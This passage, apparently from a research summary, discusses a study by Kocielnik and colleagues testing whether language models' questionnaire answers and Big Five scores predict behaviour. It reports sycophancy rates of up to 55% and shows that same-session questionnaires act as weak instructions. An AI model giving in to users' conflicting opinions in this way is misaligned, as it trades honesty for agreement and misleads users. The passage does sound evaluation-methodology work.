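The sycophancy task shows how this can happen. When the context contained a questionnaire about using independent judgement, the models gave in to the conflicting opinion 0% of the time on average. With a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, they gave in 43% of the time. When the task had its own session, they gave in 55% of the time.

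Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer at 4. The ratings are invented, but the percentages come from the averages above.

| Policy in the questionnaire | Stated intention | Follows the policy, same session | Follows the policy, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 6 | 100% | 45% |
| Defer when uncertain | 4 | 43% | 55% |

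When the model answers the questionnaire and has its behaviour tested in the same session, it more closely follows the policy it rated higher, so its intentions appear to predict its behaviour. In separate sessions, it gives in 55% of the time whichever questionnaire it answered, and the positive relationship disappears. The ratings are identical in both conditions, but the behaviour differs because the questionnaire acts as a weak instruction when it is in the same session.

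The data fit this account. The models' ratings in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.59, while their sycophantic behaviour had a correlation of −0.02. Kocielnik and colleagues also note that a shared session can influence the ratings, since a compliant model may endorse whatever policy the questionnaire describes. They recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment, where a model would not normally have just filled in a questionnaire.

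### Big Five scores and behaviour

The Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either condition. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the best average correlations in the same session were 0.06 or 0.07. Three of the 88 correlations for individual models were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance. Two of the three were in the wrong direction. In people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, so the researchers were looking for a small effect.

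The design explains part of this failure. A model's openness scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.01 when the runs differed in temperature, seed and system prompt. Almost all the variation was noise, and noise in one session can't predict behaviour in another. The more informative test used 30 personas, such as a retired businessman and a former Olympic discus thrower. With these, the openness correlation rose to 0.61, and internal consistency was similar to that of human answers. Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour in separate sessions.

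However, completing the Big Five Inventory changed what the models did next. They gave in to the conflicting opinion 17% of the time after the inventory, compared with 55% without it, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. The inventory mentions neither task. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answers make traits and values more prominent in the context, which then influences the model's choices. They did not include a control with unrelated questions, such as a 44-item geography quiz, so any long exchange before the task might have had a similar effect.

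No one has tested whether Big Five answers collected in separate contexts predict behaviour better than answers to the whole inventory. Researchers could give the same personas the inventory both ways and run every task in a new session. The study would need to be large, because the correlations are likely to be small. If one mode produced a correlation of 0.20 and the other 0.10, detecting the difference would take about 800 personas per mode, or fewer if both modes used the same personas.
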